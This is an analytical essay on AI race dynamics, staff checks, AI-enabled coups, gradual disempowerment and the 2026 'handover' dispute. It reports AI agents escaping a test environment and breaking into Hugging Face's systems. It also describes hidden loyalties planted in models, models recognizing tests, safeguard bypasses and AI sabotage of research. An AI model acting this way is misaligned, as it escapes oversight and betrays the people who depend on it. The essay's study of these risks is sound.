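Vetoes produce the unilateralist's curse in reverse. If any of five governments can block a worthwhile treaty, and each independently has a 5% chance of wrongly doing so, the treaty fails 23% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues point to the UN Security Council, where any of five permanent members can stop a resolution. AI development currently faces both problems, and both favour continuing, because one company can go ahead alone but a worldwide pause needs nearly everyone's agreement.

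One remedy is for the actors to pool their evidence before deciding. Another is for each to proceed only if the benefit looks large, on the assumption that anyone inclined to go first is probably the most optimistic member of the group. A third is to hold a vote and obey it, but Bostrom and colleagues point out that a vote among those able to act leaves out people who could have prepared to act but thought it too dangerous. This seems a serious problem for AI, because a vote among frontier developers would exclude everyone who chose not to build frontier systems.

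Bostrom and colleagues also concede that history may not support their argument. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, the secret American history of the Vietnam War, although most colleagues with access would presumably have voted against it. They suggest that people may remember the mavericks who were right better than those who were wrong, and that past societies were perhaps so deferential that a bias towards acting alone did some good. A critical blog post, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, emphasizes their concession about history. The objection is strongest where others can correct a maverick's mistake, and much weaker for a decision that might lead to losing control of an AI system.

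### When a lead does not make anyone safer

In the 2013 model, a longer lead never makes the leader less cautious. This supports a popular plan in which a safety-minded company or country gets well ahead, then uses its lead to be more careful. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) identifies conditions under which the plan fails. It models two competing states, each of which can use a new technology immediately or wait until it understands the risks.

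If the states are only moderately hostile, or the state that is behind is not very capable, the laggard does not use the technology unless it catches up. But if they are very hostile and the laggard is fairly close, it gambles on a version it does not yet understand, because it has a real chance of winning this way and little chance otherwise. In that case, the shared risk falls if the laggard catches up, because it can then compete without gambling. The leader's caution offers little protection when the disaster may start in the other country. Armstrong and colleagues ruled out that possibility by assuming that only the winner's AI can cause a disaster.

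Stafford and colleagues also found that safety research can backfire. Suppose a powerful system has a 40% chance of causing a disaster, and two states both consider it too dangerous to use. Researchers then reduce the chance to 20%, and one state decides to use it. The risk of disaster has risen from zero to 20%, because neither state was using the system before. Reducing the chance further, from 20% to 5%, would help, since the state is already using the system. The researchers would do harm only if they stopped when the system was just safe enough for a state to use it.

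### When rivals would choose to slow down

A disaster would also ruin the company that caused it, so self-interest might be enough to make rivals slow down. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two profit-seeking firms that can change speed at any moment. A safety threshold, representing progress in safety research and public preparedness, rises at a fixed fraction *g* of the firms' top speed. While the more advanced firm is above the threshold, both risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

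A firm's profits grow at rate α with its own capability and shrink at the smaller rate β with its rival's. Let λ be the effective hazard, a single rate that sums up how dangerous it is to race from the threshold. There are three cases:

- **Low danger:** if λ is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), racing is stable, and the firms cannot keep to the safe pace permanently.
- **Middling danger:** if λ is between that value and (1 − *g*)α, racing and keeping to the safe pace are both stable.
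- **High danger:** if λ is above (1 − *g*)α, keeping to the safe pace is stable and constant racing is not.

In one example, α is 2, β is 1 and *g* is 0.5, so the boundaries are 0.5 and 1. The hazard is 0.9, which puts the firms in the middle case. If the leader slows down for a while and its rival never does, the leader's expected payoff is 0.3396. Racing gives it 0.3448, about 1.5% more, so it races. Yet both firms would do better if both slowed down, and each would be willing to if it expected the other to follow.

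*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) describes rivalry between states in the same way and calls it a *trust dilemma*. Each side prefers joint restraint to a joint race but does not want to be the only one holding back. Even inspections that are far from perfect could then make cooperation possible, because neither side wants to cheat.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) takes the opposite view and treats the contest as a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing is better for each side whatever the other does. It assumes that states care about their relative strength, and that defeat by a rival is an immediate danger while losing control of AI is a later one. Under these assumptions, each state reduces safety to the bare minimum.

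A state's incentive to break a moratorium depends on how much the winner of the race gains. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026) gives a state a payoff of 1 for winning safely and 1 − *W* for losing safely, where *W* is the winner's advantage. It assumes that a racing state that wins avoids catastrophe 85% of the time. If two states are equal, a catastrophe counts as 0, and a state racing alone is sure to win (a simpler assumption than the paper's), then a state racing alone can expect 0.85. Under a moratorium, with equal chances of coming out ahead later, each state can expect 1 − *W*/2. Breaking the moratorium is therefore better only if *W* is more than 0.3. If the other state is already racing, however, joining in is better for any *W* above zero. The states therefore face a trust dilemma when *W* is below 0.3 and a prisoner's dilemma when it is above.

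*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that even a terrible catastrophe would not deter players from competing if the winner takes everything and the harm falls on all of them alike. A state that expects its rival to cause the catastrophe anyway gains no safety by staying out, so the size of the catastrophe does not affect its decision. Firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model do respond to danger, because a pause by the leader reduces it. The disagreement is therefore partly about whether one side's restraint would make a disaster less likely or merely change who causes it. Restraint probably helps when one developer is well ahead, but when several are close together, it helps only if the others follow.

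Information also has different effects in the two models. Armstrong's teams choose once, and knowing that the race is close makes them take more risk. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can watch each other and respond. If a firm hides its best models until release, it can build a lead before its rival notices, and the longer the rival takes to notice, the more attractive cheating becomes. At middling levels of danger, restraint lasts only if that delay is short enough. So a developer might do well to show its rivals how fast it is moving without revealing its methods, which is roughly what METR's redacted assessment of Anthropic achieved.

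### One prize, no contracts and no enforcer

The 2013 model assumes that there is a single prize and that nobody can make or enforce an agreement. Both assumptions are open to doubt. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) warns that there may be no single winner if several developers reach advanced AI at about the same time, or if spies and independent discovery spread it. Finishing first could then be worth much less. But developers decide how cautious to be before they know whether there will be a single winner, and a chief executive who expects a decisive prize will behave as if there is one.

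Rivals can sometimes keep an agreement without a court to enforce it, since each can stop cooperating if the other cheats. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes a pact in which the laggard gives up one dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When the rewards of coming first are high, though, the pact prevents a race only if the gap between the two is of certain sizes. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests judging a treaty by how much the first side to break it would improve its chance of winning. By that test, a treaty could survive some cheating if the cheater gained only a slight lead.

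An outside enforcer could make more difference than any of this. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models the period between AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab counts only its own share of the danger that its speed adds, but it keeps the whole benefit of arriving sooner. The main results are:

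| Arrangement | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Five labs racing | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three labs racing | 18 months | 75% |
| Two labs racing | 27.7 months | 53% |
| One rule for all three, delaying them by at most 12 months | 30 months | 47% |
| One rule for all three, with no limit on the delay | 69 months | 6% |

The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan adjusted the model until three labs would choose to race at that speed, so these figures are not forecasts. In the last row, labs would cut the share of their computing power that goes to research on more capable models from 50% to 0.06%, nearly halting that research. The rule maximizes the labs' joint payoff, which excludes what customers would lose by waiting and what everyone else would lose in a catastrophe.

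The comparisons between policies are more useful than the percentages. One lab slowing down alone achieves much less than a rule binding every lab, because its rivals slow only part of the way. Requiring more safety effort also achieves less than limiting speed. If every lab had to raise the share of its computing power devoted to safety from 5% to 25%, the chance of catastrophe would fall only from 75% to about 54%, partly because the labs would respond to the added safety by going faster. Gan therefore expects little slowing from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary September 2026 agreement that provides for audits but sets no speed limit.

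Gan's most unexpected result is that labs in the model would choose the slow pace by themselves if they all published their capability discoveries immediately, because nobody could get ahead. In practice, labs would keep some work back, and foreign rivals would read whatever was published.

Congress could in principle be the enforcer for American companies. No comparable body has authority over both the United States and China, so the models without an enforcer fit relations between states better than those between companies in one country.

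### How long a review takes

A rule can also fail because it comes too late. One way to measure the delay is by how much the length of task that AI can complete grows in the meantime, counted in the time a skilled person would need. Suppose this length doubles every four months. It would then double about once during a 120-day government review and six times during a two-year effort to pass a statute. If the best model could do a day's work at the start, the best model could do about two days' work when the review ended and 64 days' work when the statute passed.

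The next table repeats the calculation for other rates and adds Anthropic's 14-day wait. Each figure is how many times longer the tasks become during the wait.

| If task length doubles every | 14-day wait | 120-day review | Two-year statute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 1.2 | 3.9 | 4,096 |
| 4 months | 1.1 | 2 | 64 |
| 12 months | 1.03 | 1.3 | 4 |

This comparison is calculated from an assumed rate and is not evidence that the rate will continue. A small change in the rate would also change the two-year column enormously. A task that is twice as long does not mean twice the danger. An AI could get much better at long programming jobs without becoming harder to control, or a modest improvement could be enough to let it escape supervision.

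The effect of a review depends on what stops during it. If the company is barred from releasing the model but keeps using it for research, the model will be one doubling out of date by the time the regulator approves it. If all work on the next model stops, only rival companies will have advanced. A law can avoid some of the problem of going out of date by giving a regulator power to act on future models instead of listing today's.

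Assuming steady doubling may even understate the problem for slow institutions. In Gan's racing scenario, the labs take about 15 months to get halfway through the period and only three months to finish it, and those last three months account for three quarters of the danger. If research continued during a 120-day review that began at the halfway point, the review would finish about a month after the period ended.

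### Whether AI development is a race at all

Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts disputes the comparison to an arms race. In her 2023 TIME essay *AI Is Not an Arms Race*, she argued that a country in an ordinary arms race can at least win by being faster. With AI, the winner may be the AI itself, in which case hurrying is a mistake even for someone purely selfish. She compared AI development to a crowd standing on thin ice with riches on the far shore. Everyone can get across by walking carefully, but a person who sprints for fear that a neighbour will sprint may drown everyone.

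Fudenberg and Koh's high-danger case supports Grace's argument, since constant racing is not stable there. But it requires the firms to agree that the danger is high. If one firm estimates a hazard of 0.3 where the others estimate 1.2, it may see an ordinary race that it ought to win, and the unilateralist's curse suggests that the most optimistic firm will set the pace. Fear of falling behind can also drive a race, even without such optimism. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable. Grace's argument is thus better as advice than as a prediction, because it gives a selfish leader a good reason to slow down but the leader may not believe it.

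Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, doubt that the AI race has a finish line. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI will spread through society over decades, because organizations are slow to change how they work. On this view, as Genewein and colleagues summarize it, AI would matter about as much as the internet or the smartphone, and societies would have time to adapt. A company a few months behind would lose some customers but could win them back later. Nothing would justify gambling with everyone's safety, and ordinary regulators could do much of what is needed to govern AI.

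The usual reply is that a developer can use AI on its own research without waiting for society. METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before shows that this speedup has begun, but not that it will grow into a decisive lead. Human decisions and scarce computing power could still limit it. Competition can also weaken caution even when there is no decisive lead to win. In Gan's model, a lab a year ahead of two equal rivals wins the main commercial prize only 55% of the time, compared with a third of the time if all three are level, and even this moderate advantage is enough to produce the 18-month race.

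The evidence as of late 2026 better supports the claim that developers compete on speed than the stronger claim that whoever is first will win everything. Competition on speed may be enough to make a company cut its precautions, but the remedy depends more on whether the stronger claim is true. If a few weeks' lead decided everything, a developer would have good reason to break any agreement it could break in secret. If being second is only a disadvantage, a rule that binds all the developers has a fair chance of lasting.

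## What happens to human checks when AI does the staff's work

A chief executive who gives in to competition and orders a risky step still needs people to carry it out. In the earlier example, where a safety lead objects to using a new model to build its successor, researchers would have to put the model to work and engineers to keep it running. Any of them could refuse, work slowly, tell a journalist or resign. Hardly any charter mentions this power, but leaders have to take it into account. They may be able to ignore it once AI can do the same jobs.

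Staff can use their power for or against caution. OpenAI's employees used it against their board in 2023, when they threatened to leave unless Altman returned. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and warned publicly that AI could destroy humanity. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune (2026), and two current Anthropic employees replied in agreement. A resignation like this can alarm the public and legislators, but the person who resigns has no say in what the company trains next.

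### Why replacing staff might matter

The argument has five steps:

1. To carry out a major decision, a leader needs the work of many people.
2. Those people can refuse, leak or resign, so a sensible leader avoids orders that would provoke them.
3. As AI takes over more of the work, the leader needs fewer people.
4. The AI obeys orders that some of those people would have refused.
5. Boards, courts and laws must then stop abuses that staff used to prevent, and they have never had to do so alone.

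A leader who needs fewer people to carry out a harmful order will usually find it easier to get it done. Suppose an order needs 50 people, and each independently has a 5% chance of refusing. All 50 will comply only about 8% of the time. If the order needs five people, all five will comply 77% of the time. If 50 copies of one AI model do the work instead, they will probably all make the same choice, so a 5% chance of refusal leaves the order with about a 95% chance of going through. These percentages are only illustrative, because real employees don't decide independently. Leaders hire loyal people, and one open refusal can encourage others.

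The fourth step is the most open to doubt, because developers can train AI to refuse. Anthropic wrote a constitution describing the character and values it wants its model Claude to have. In it, Anthropic asks Claude not to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize power illegitimately. If such training works, all 50 copies would refuse, and nobody could threaten them with losing their jobs. But whoever controls the training could remove the refusal from all 50 at once. The check would therefore depend on who is allowed to retrain the model and whether anyone else would find out.

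The third step has partly happened. InfoCom's *Ερευνητές προειδοποιούν ότι η πρόοδος στην AI μπορεί να ξεπεράσει την ανθρώπινη* (2026), a Greek news report, says that about 70% of OpenAI's researchers use four or more AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. It also describes a paper that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark and others signed in a personal capacity. The signatories warn that as people withdraw from AI research, they may lose the chance to spot problems and the expertise to fix them.

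That loss could come well before staff lose the power to refuse, because engineers cannot object to steps they never noticed. In July, hundreds of OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The operation was so large that outside researchers needed AI to analyse it.

### A coup with few helpers

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, a research nonprofit, apply the argument to the seizure of a state in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). People plotting a coup have always needed soldiers to obey them and officials to keep the country running. Davidson and colleagues describe three ways in which AI could make up for a lack of willing helpers:

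- **Loyalty to a leader:** a head of government replaces soldiers and civil servants with AI that obeys him personally, even when he breaks the law.
- **Hidden loyalty:** someone inside a developer secretly trains a model to serve them. Other institutions adopt the model, and it may pass the same loyalty on to the models it helps to build.
- **Exclusive access:** a few people keep the best models for themselves and use them to plan, hack or design weapons far better than anyone who might oppose them.

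A president who relied on loyal AI soldiers would first have to automate much of the army, which would be slow and hard to hide. A plotter could avoid this problem by building hidden loyalty into a model years before any army used it. Exclusive access already exists in a mild form, since Anthropic's researchers spent the autumn working with models the public did not have.

The claim that the plotters would face no capable opponent is much less certain. Several developers are at a similar stage, and a company a few weeks ahead could not count on defeating a government that had rival companies' models. Even a successful plotter would need banks, courts and provincial officials to accept the result. The best counterargument is that a fast transition could turn a few weeks' lead into a very large one, and that neither rivals nor governments can prepare for a capability they have not heard of.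 The danger therefore depends heavily on how quickly AI improves and how much outsiders know.

Davidson and colleagues want developers to train AI to refuse to help with coups, let auditors look for hidden loyalties, and give more than one institution access to the strongest models. These are sensible replacements for staff refusal, which constrained leaders simply because they needed staff. But somebody must design, pay for and enforce each replacement, often against the wishes of the leader it would constrain.

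A supplier can also refuse. In *Dean Ball on Who Should Control AI*, Mounk and Ball discuss a 2024 contract that let the US Defense Department use Claude, but not for mass domestic surveillance or for weapons that select and kill people with no human involved. When the department later tried to renegotiate, Anthropic kept both limits, and the government designated Claude a supply-chain risk. Anthropic's refusal checked the government a little, as refusals by soldiers and intelligence officers have in the past. But a government that dislikes one company's conditions can buy from another, and it can replace a software supplier much faster than an army.

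### A state that is too strong or too weak

A free society can also lose its balance without a coup. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) starts from the idea of a *narrow corridor*, developed by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson. In the corridor, the state is strong enough to enforce the law, and society is strong enough to restrain the state. A society outside it has either a "despotic Leviathan", a state that nobody can restrain, or an "absent Leviathan", a state too weak to govern.

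Bullock and colleagues consider AI that performs as well as the top tenth of skilled adults across a wide range of intellectual tasks. They trace its effects at three levels:

- **Individual decisions:** officials use discretion, for example when a benefits officer overlooks a late form or questions an unfair instruction. An automated system could apply the same instruction to everyone.
- **Agencies:** offices full of people become large software systems, which fewer insiders understand or could obstruct.
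- **Democracy:** the ways in which citizens tell governments what they want also change, and officials could watch citizens far more cheaply.

All of this could make the state overbearing. Meanwhile, companies and other private groups might adopt AI faster than the state, until the state can no longer enforce its laws on them.

A theory that allows movement in either direction is hard to refute, and the two pressures might partly cancel out. Governments also adopt technology slowly. Bullock and colleagues mention a tax department whose AI system flagged fraudulent firms. Inspectors confirmed that the firms did not exist, but the department had no clear process for acting on the warnings, and it followed up late and inconsistently.

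A department this slow would be hard to use for tyranny, but it would also struggle to regulate companies that update their systems every few weeks. Slow adoption is therefore a reason to worry less about a despotic state and more about an absent one. For frontier AI, there is currently more evidence for the second worry, because governments depend on developers for most of what they know about the newest models.

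The remedies include privacy-protecting technology, rules that officials can adapt quickly, and institutions in which people still supervise the AI. By supervising it, the benefits officer would keep some of the power to object, provided the officer has enough time and knowledge to disagree with the AI.

### When nobody seizes power

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues describe a slower danger that doesn't require anyone to plot or seize power. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people reasonably well partly because they depend on people. Employers need workers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and a culture needs people to create and spread it. If AI meets these needs instead, institutions will have less reason to look after humans. Each replacement may be sensible for whoever makes it, but losing human influence in one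 area makes losing it elsewhere more likely, as when companies that need few workers use their wealth to influence the law.

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who is now head of strategic futures at OpenAI, gives an example in *The Silent Consensus*, an essay on OpenAI's website that presents his own views. He imagines a company whose AI does nearly everything better than its competitors, even those whose staff use AI. If human managers only slow the company down, its owners have a strong incentive to let the AI make the decisions. If this happens across the economy, people lose control of commerce without anyone taking it from them. *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, a talk by OpenAI co-founder John Schulman, applies the same reasoning to armies and governments.

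Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns against superintelligence, warns in his paper *Control Inversion* that increasingly autonomous AI will "absorb power" from its owners instead of granting it to them (summarized by Clark, 2025, in *Import AI 435*). If he is right, competitors in the AI race misjudge what they would win, because even the country that came first would lose control. Katja Grace makes a similar objection to calling AI an arms race.

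The most obvious objection to this view is that people would still have votes and property. Shareholders rarely work for the companies they own, and pensioners keep their political influence after they stop working, so everyone else might keep theirs too. One reply is that pensioners live in a state that still depends on workers. States funded by oil revenue instead of taxes are a partial precedent for a state that doesn't, and many give their citizens little say. Norway is an exception, probably because it was a firmly established democracy before it found oil. Its example suggests that countries with strong institutions could keep them, but it doesn't show whether those institutions would survive if the state needed nobody's work.

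In *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, Sahoo (2026) tries to simulate the process. In the paper's account, institutions focus on visible crises, treat human deliberation as a wasteful delay and give more decisions to AI. Each time they bypass people, those people become less able to judge or contest the next decision. In the simulation, human capacity falls too low to recover in 15 to 20 years. Giving people formal ways to contest decisions and reserving attention for serious long-term problems delays this to 25 to 35 years but does not prevent it.

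These dates follow from assumptions and are not a forecast. If people lose skills every time they are bypassed, and rebuilding those skills always costs too much, a permanent decline is unsurprising. Real institutions sometimes rebuild, often after a scandal or a disaster. Sahoo's proposed remedies are still worth considering. They include budgets that cannot be diverted in emergencies and a requirement that people deliberate over some decisions even when AI would decide faster.

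The remedies for these dangers can conflict. Giving many institutions access to powerful AI makes a coup harder, but it may speed up the replacement of people everywhere and help private groups become more powerful than the state. Restricting AI to a few trusted groups may slow both trends, but it makes a coup easier. Keeping people in important jobs helps against both abuse and drift, but a company that does so may lose business to competitors that replace them.

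### What outsiders cannot see

Each of these dangers could begin inside an AI company, with a model that nobody outside has heard of. In *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), Charlotte Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, describe two main risks of companies using their own models internally. A company could automate its own research and lose control of the result without the public knowing, or it could quietly gain so much ability that it threatens democratic institutions. They recommend that companies extend their safety frameworks to internal use, set rules on who may use a model and for what, and share some of this information with governments.

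Apollo went further in late 2026. According to Mowshowitz, it warned about handover and called on the US government to quickly get a much better view of the situation through reports on how much of AI development the companies have automated. The scientists whose paper InfoCom describes want similar disclosure.

Public release gives outsiders a chance to test a model, though their tests may be limited. When the UK's AI Security Institute tested the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in the spring of 2026, its experts found a general way around them in six hours. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but the institute could not properly test the final version, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). OpenAI also had no duty to follow the institute's advice. A model used only internally may get even less outside testing.

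Paul Christiano, who researches alignment (getting AI to pursue the aims its developers intend), thinks risk assessment and governance are probably "not mature enough to notice when things are starting to go off the rails" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*). He estimates a one-in-three chance that, without a slowdown, AI able to overthrow the government will exist within a year. Many experts would put the chance far lower, but his point about detection does not depend on the date.

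Staff are still the most likely source of warnings. Congress might protect them. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, sees signs of large majorities for whistleblower protection and compulsory incident reports. But whistleblower laws work only while there are people who can see something worth reporting. As AI replaces those people, governments will need routine reports and inspections that do not depend on an employee speaking up.

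A useful report from an AI company would state what share of its research AI performs, how many people can stop a training run, how many can remove a model's refusals, and how many read the records of what its AI agents do. Outsiders could then track the loss of human checks from year to year without learning how the company trains its models.

Disclosure also carries risks, because a government that knows exactly what a company has built also knows what to seize. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues support more visibility into automated AI research but want to avoid creating a regulator that someone could easily misuse, for example to concentrate power in a small set of companies. They reached this position while assessing the 2026 employees' letter on slowing AI, and they are unsure that a slowdown would do more good than harm.

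People who expect institutions to cope interpret the recent incidents differently. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents* argues that known methods would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in and that OpenAI did not take adequate precautions. The essay recommends making companies liable for what their agents do and setting standards for how they organize safety work. It is "cautiously optimistic" that control of AI can keep up with its abilities if companies and governments invest enough.

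This is a good answer to the claim that nobody could supervise large numbers of AI agents, but a weaker answer to the fear of a coup, because better control over AI also gives more power to whoever controls it. A company could follow every security standard and still use a perfectly obedient AI workforce to do something its former staff would have refused to do.

### The handover dispute of autumn 2026

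AI that sometimes disobeys its leaders would be making some of the most important decisions itself, though it might seem safer if leaders with obedient AI are dangerous. In the autumn of 2026, people quarreled publicly over whether developers secretly or openly want AI to make such decisions.

In a Harvard lecture on 22 October, which he adapted into his essay, Ball described a "silent consensus" that human primacy will end, and the phrase became one of the dispute's slogans. He says people in the industry usually whisper this view or leave it unsaid. He later told Axios that it was "an extraordinarily common view in AI safety circles", though not everyone who holds it welcomes the prospect. In November, Altman said, "I want people to have the agency over the future". Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote, "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." NDTV Profit's *Dario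 Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'* collects these remarks.

On 25 November, Axios named Anthropic in a report based on unnamed sources, which Yeni Şafak summarizes in *Tech leaders push back on Anthropic view of handing power to AI*. The sources claimed that some employees close to Amodei agreed that humans will and should safely hand over authority instead of fighting to keep it. The executives criticizing the idea run Anthropic's competitors, so they had a commercial reason to spread this account, though it could still be true.

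Amodei replied the same day that "turning over governance to AI is a terrible idea". He wrote that advocates of autocracy have always promised faster and better decisions, and that the case against them "applies word for word against governance by AI". He distinguished governing from particular tasks, such as driving a car or designing a drug, which he thinks it is often good to automate. He also wants limits on using AI to build its successors, and repeated that Anthropic does not expect it to be safe for Claude to build new frontier models without meaningful human supervision. He thinks his rivals repeat slogans about human control while selling much the same products.

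The public record supports Amodei's account of his own views. Mowshowitz, who often criticizes Anthropic, found Amodei's denial consistent with his other public statements. The closest Mowshowitz came to finding contrary evidence was a 2023 slide about Anthropic's safety policy, which he doubts the company fully approved. This evidence does not settle what other employees believe, and Amodei's statement does not explain how humans would keep control of much more capable AI.

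It also leaves open who chose to build such AI. Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* objects that a democratic process would begin by asking whether to build it, and that "No one voted for this". Amodei partly conceded this in 2025, telling CBS News in *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path* that he was "deeply uncomfortable" with a few companies and a few people making such decisions. He has since suggested joint oversight by several elected governments, but expects it to take years to arrange.

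Part of the disagreement comes from using "handoff" to mean two things. In *Types of Handoff to AIs*, Daniel Kokotajlo (2026) distinguishes handing over decisions, where AI acts on its own authority, from handing over trust, where the AI could betray people and they can only hope it will not. A chief executive could approve every step of an automated research project and still have handed over trust if nobody at the company understood the work well enough to spot sabotage.

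Amodei clearly rejects handing over decisions about how to govern. His colleague Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, also rejects the silent consensus, according to Mowshowitz. But it is harder to avoid trusting AI. Earlier in 2026, Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* quoted Leike's hope for a model "that we trust more than ourselves to do this research well", meaning alignment research, which is supposed to keep AI under control. Leike is optimistic because he thinks developers can correct mistakes as they go. "We can evolve our mitigations and safeguards incrementally with our models," he told Transformer in *No, alignment isn’t solved*. This works only if people discover the mistakes while they can still correct them.

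In a statement that November, OpenAI wrote that "there should be evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", even if the AI is perfectly aligned. It also wants developers to show they have sufficient safeguards before they pass each of a series of capability thresholds. At the first threshold, the main test would be whether people can still monitor the model. OpenAI added that it "would rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that gives up human control.

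OpenAI suggests measuring capability with several tests, including *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the words that actually come next a typical probability of one in eight, its perplexity is 8, and a better model scores lower. The measure is convenient because developers already calculate it, but it is a rough guide to danger. Bullock and colleagues note that perplexity does not reliably predict how well a model will do a specific task, and a developer can also make a model more capable by giving it better tools. OpenAI names no maximum and no body to enforce one, and it leaves "society" to decide how far AI should exceed humans.

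Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who works on safety at OpenAI, offers a more technical plan. As Mowshowitz describes it, people would use trustworthy AI to monitor other AI, keep the trustworthy systems ahead, and prevent the rest from becoming capable enough to endanger the world. Barak thinks the plan will fail on the current path. To work, it would need a limit on the speed of AI progress, and he does not know a good way to set or enforce one.

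Mowshowitz concludes that "The Plan is No Plan". He believes most AI leaders know people do not want a handover. But he thinks every alternative they have offered is either worse or would quickly fall apart. Shortly before, in *AI #197*, he wrote that "'Handover is not the plan' is not a plan". His own answer is to avoid building superintelligence. In *AI #195*, he had invited any company with a better plan to tell him about it.

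Mowshowitz's criticism of the published proposals is fair, since nearly all of them lack a way to make every developer stop at the same point. It is less convincing as a claim that no workable plan can exist. Barak's proposal would be much more plausible if a binding limit on speed were possible, and even Mowshowitz's own solution needs someone to enforce it.

Some people accept a limited handover and try to make it safer. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* describes AI that takes over managing the risks but stays open to correction by a group of humans, perhaps part of the US government. The first such systems would improve their own alignment, so they would not have to be perfect at the start. *three thoughts on civilisational handoff*, a LessWrong post, suggests that AI might later hand decisions back, and that people should therefore keep their decision-making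 institutions in the meantime. Both ideas require humans to remain competent enough to correct AI or take over from it, an ability Sahoo expects them to lose.

Efforts to keep humans in charge can also concentrate power in very few people. The Harvard Salient's *Dean Ball and the “Human Chauvinism” Trap of AI*, a hostile account of Ball's lecture, reports that he considered restricting knowledge about AI to a trusted few and perhaps nationalizing the industry. The writer fears a government-backed monopoly. A state that took these steps could prevent a handover to AI and still create the conditions for a coup.

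### What could test these arguments

Few of these claims have been tested in practice. Nobody has used AI to carry out a coup, and no government has let AI replace most of its officials. Researchers and governments could still look for early signs of either.

| Claim | What would support it | What would weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| AI removes the staff's check | Models carry out abusive orders that employees refuse in the same exercise | Models refuse at least as often, and no single person can retrain them |
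| Hidden loyalties can escape audits | Auditors miss loyalties that another team has planted | Auditors find them without being told what to look for |
| AI upsets the balance between state and society | Automated agencies reverse fewer wrongful decisions, or lose their ability to enforce rules on companies | Citizens win appeals as often as before, and companies still obey |
| Human influence shrinks gradually | Officials almost never reject AI advice and cannot work without it | Officials often reject the advice, and the results justify them |
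| Developers have no alternative to handover | A developer passes its own threshold without the safeguards it promised | A developer stops at the threshold while a rival is close behind |

Researchers already build *model organisms*, models with known faults, to test detection methods, as Transformer explains. They could study hidden loyalties the same way. Finding a loyalty that researchers had planted would be encouraging, but a real plotter might hide one better than they did, and a capable model might behave well because it recognizes the test.

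The evidence on human competence would be easier to collect. Once a year, a developer could time its staff as they diagnose a fault in a training run without AI. If they took longer each year, or could no longer do it, the developer would have measured the loss of competence that Pachocki, Clark and the other signatories fear.

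## How AI companies have acted when caution was costly

A company gives up little by making a general promise to be careful. The promise becomes useful evidence only when keeping it would mean losing money, staff or a lead over rivals. AI companies have faced several such choices since 2023, and the results have been mixed.

### OpenAI's board in November 2023

OpenAI's nonprofit board could dismiss the chief executive, and its duty was to the company's mission, not to investors. On 17 November 2023, four of the six directors used this power to dismiss Sam Altman. One was Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist. The other three, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner, came from outside the company. They announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them but gave no examples.

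Within three days, Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, had offered jobs to Altman and anyone who followed him, and more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to accept unless the directors resigned and brought him back. Even Sutskever signed. Many employees were about to sell shares at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion, and a mass resignation would probably have ended the sale. By 22 November Altman had his job back. McCauley, Toner and Sutskever left the board, while D'Angelo stayed on with two new directors.

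OpenAI's directors agreed to take Sam Altman back because otherwise they would have governed a company with almost no staff. Nobody broke a rule or changed a charter to force that decision. It remains the clearest case of employees and investors overriding an AI company's board.

Altman's dismissal is weaker evidence about safety decisions. WilmerHale, a law firm that reviewed the dismissal for the new board, concluded in March 2024 that it resulted from a breakdown in trust, not concern about product safety or the pace of development. Two months later, Toner said that Altman had repeatedly given the directors inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Both accounts may be right. The board was not trying to stop a particular model, but directors can hardly supervise safety if they can't rely on what the chief executive tells them about it.

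Sutskever said in an October 2025 deposition, for a lawsuit brought by Elon Musk, that he had considered removing Altman for at least a year. He had written the outside directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a pattern of lying. Much of the material came from Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer. Sutskever thought the board had rushed the dismissal because it was inexperienced. He also recalled that in the days after it, directors discussed a merger with Anthropic that would have put Anthropic's leaders in charge.

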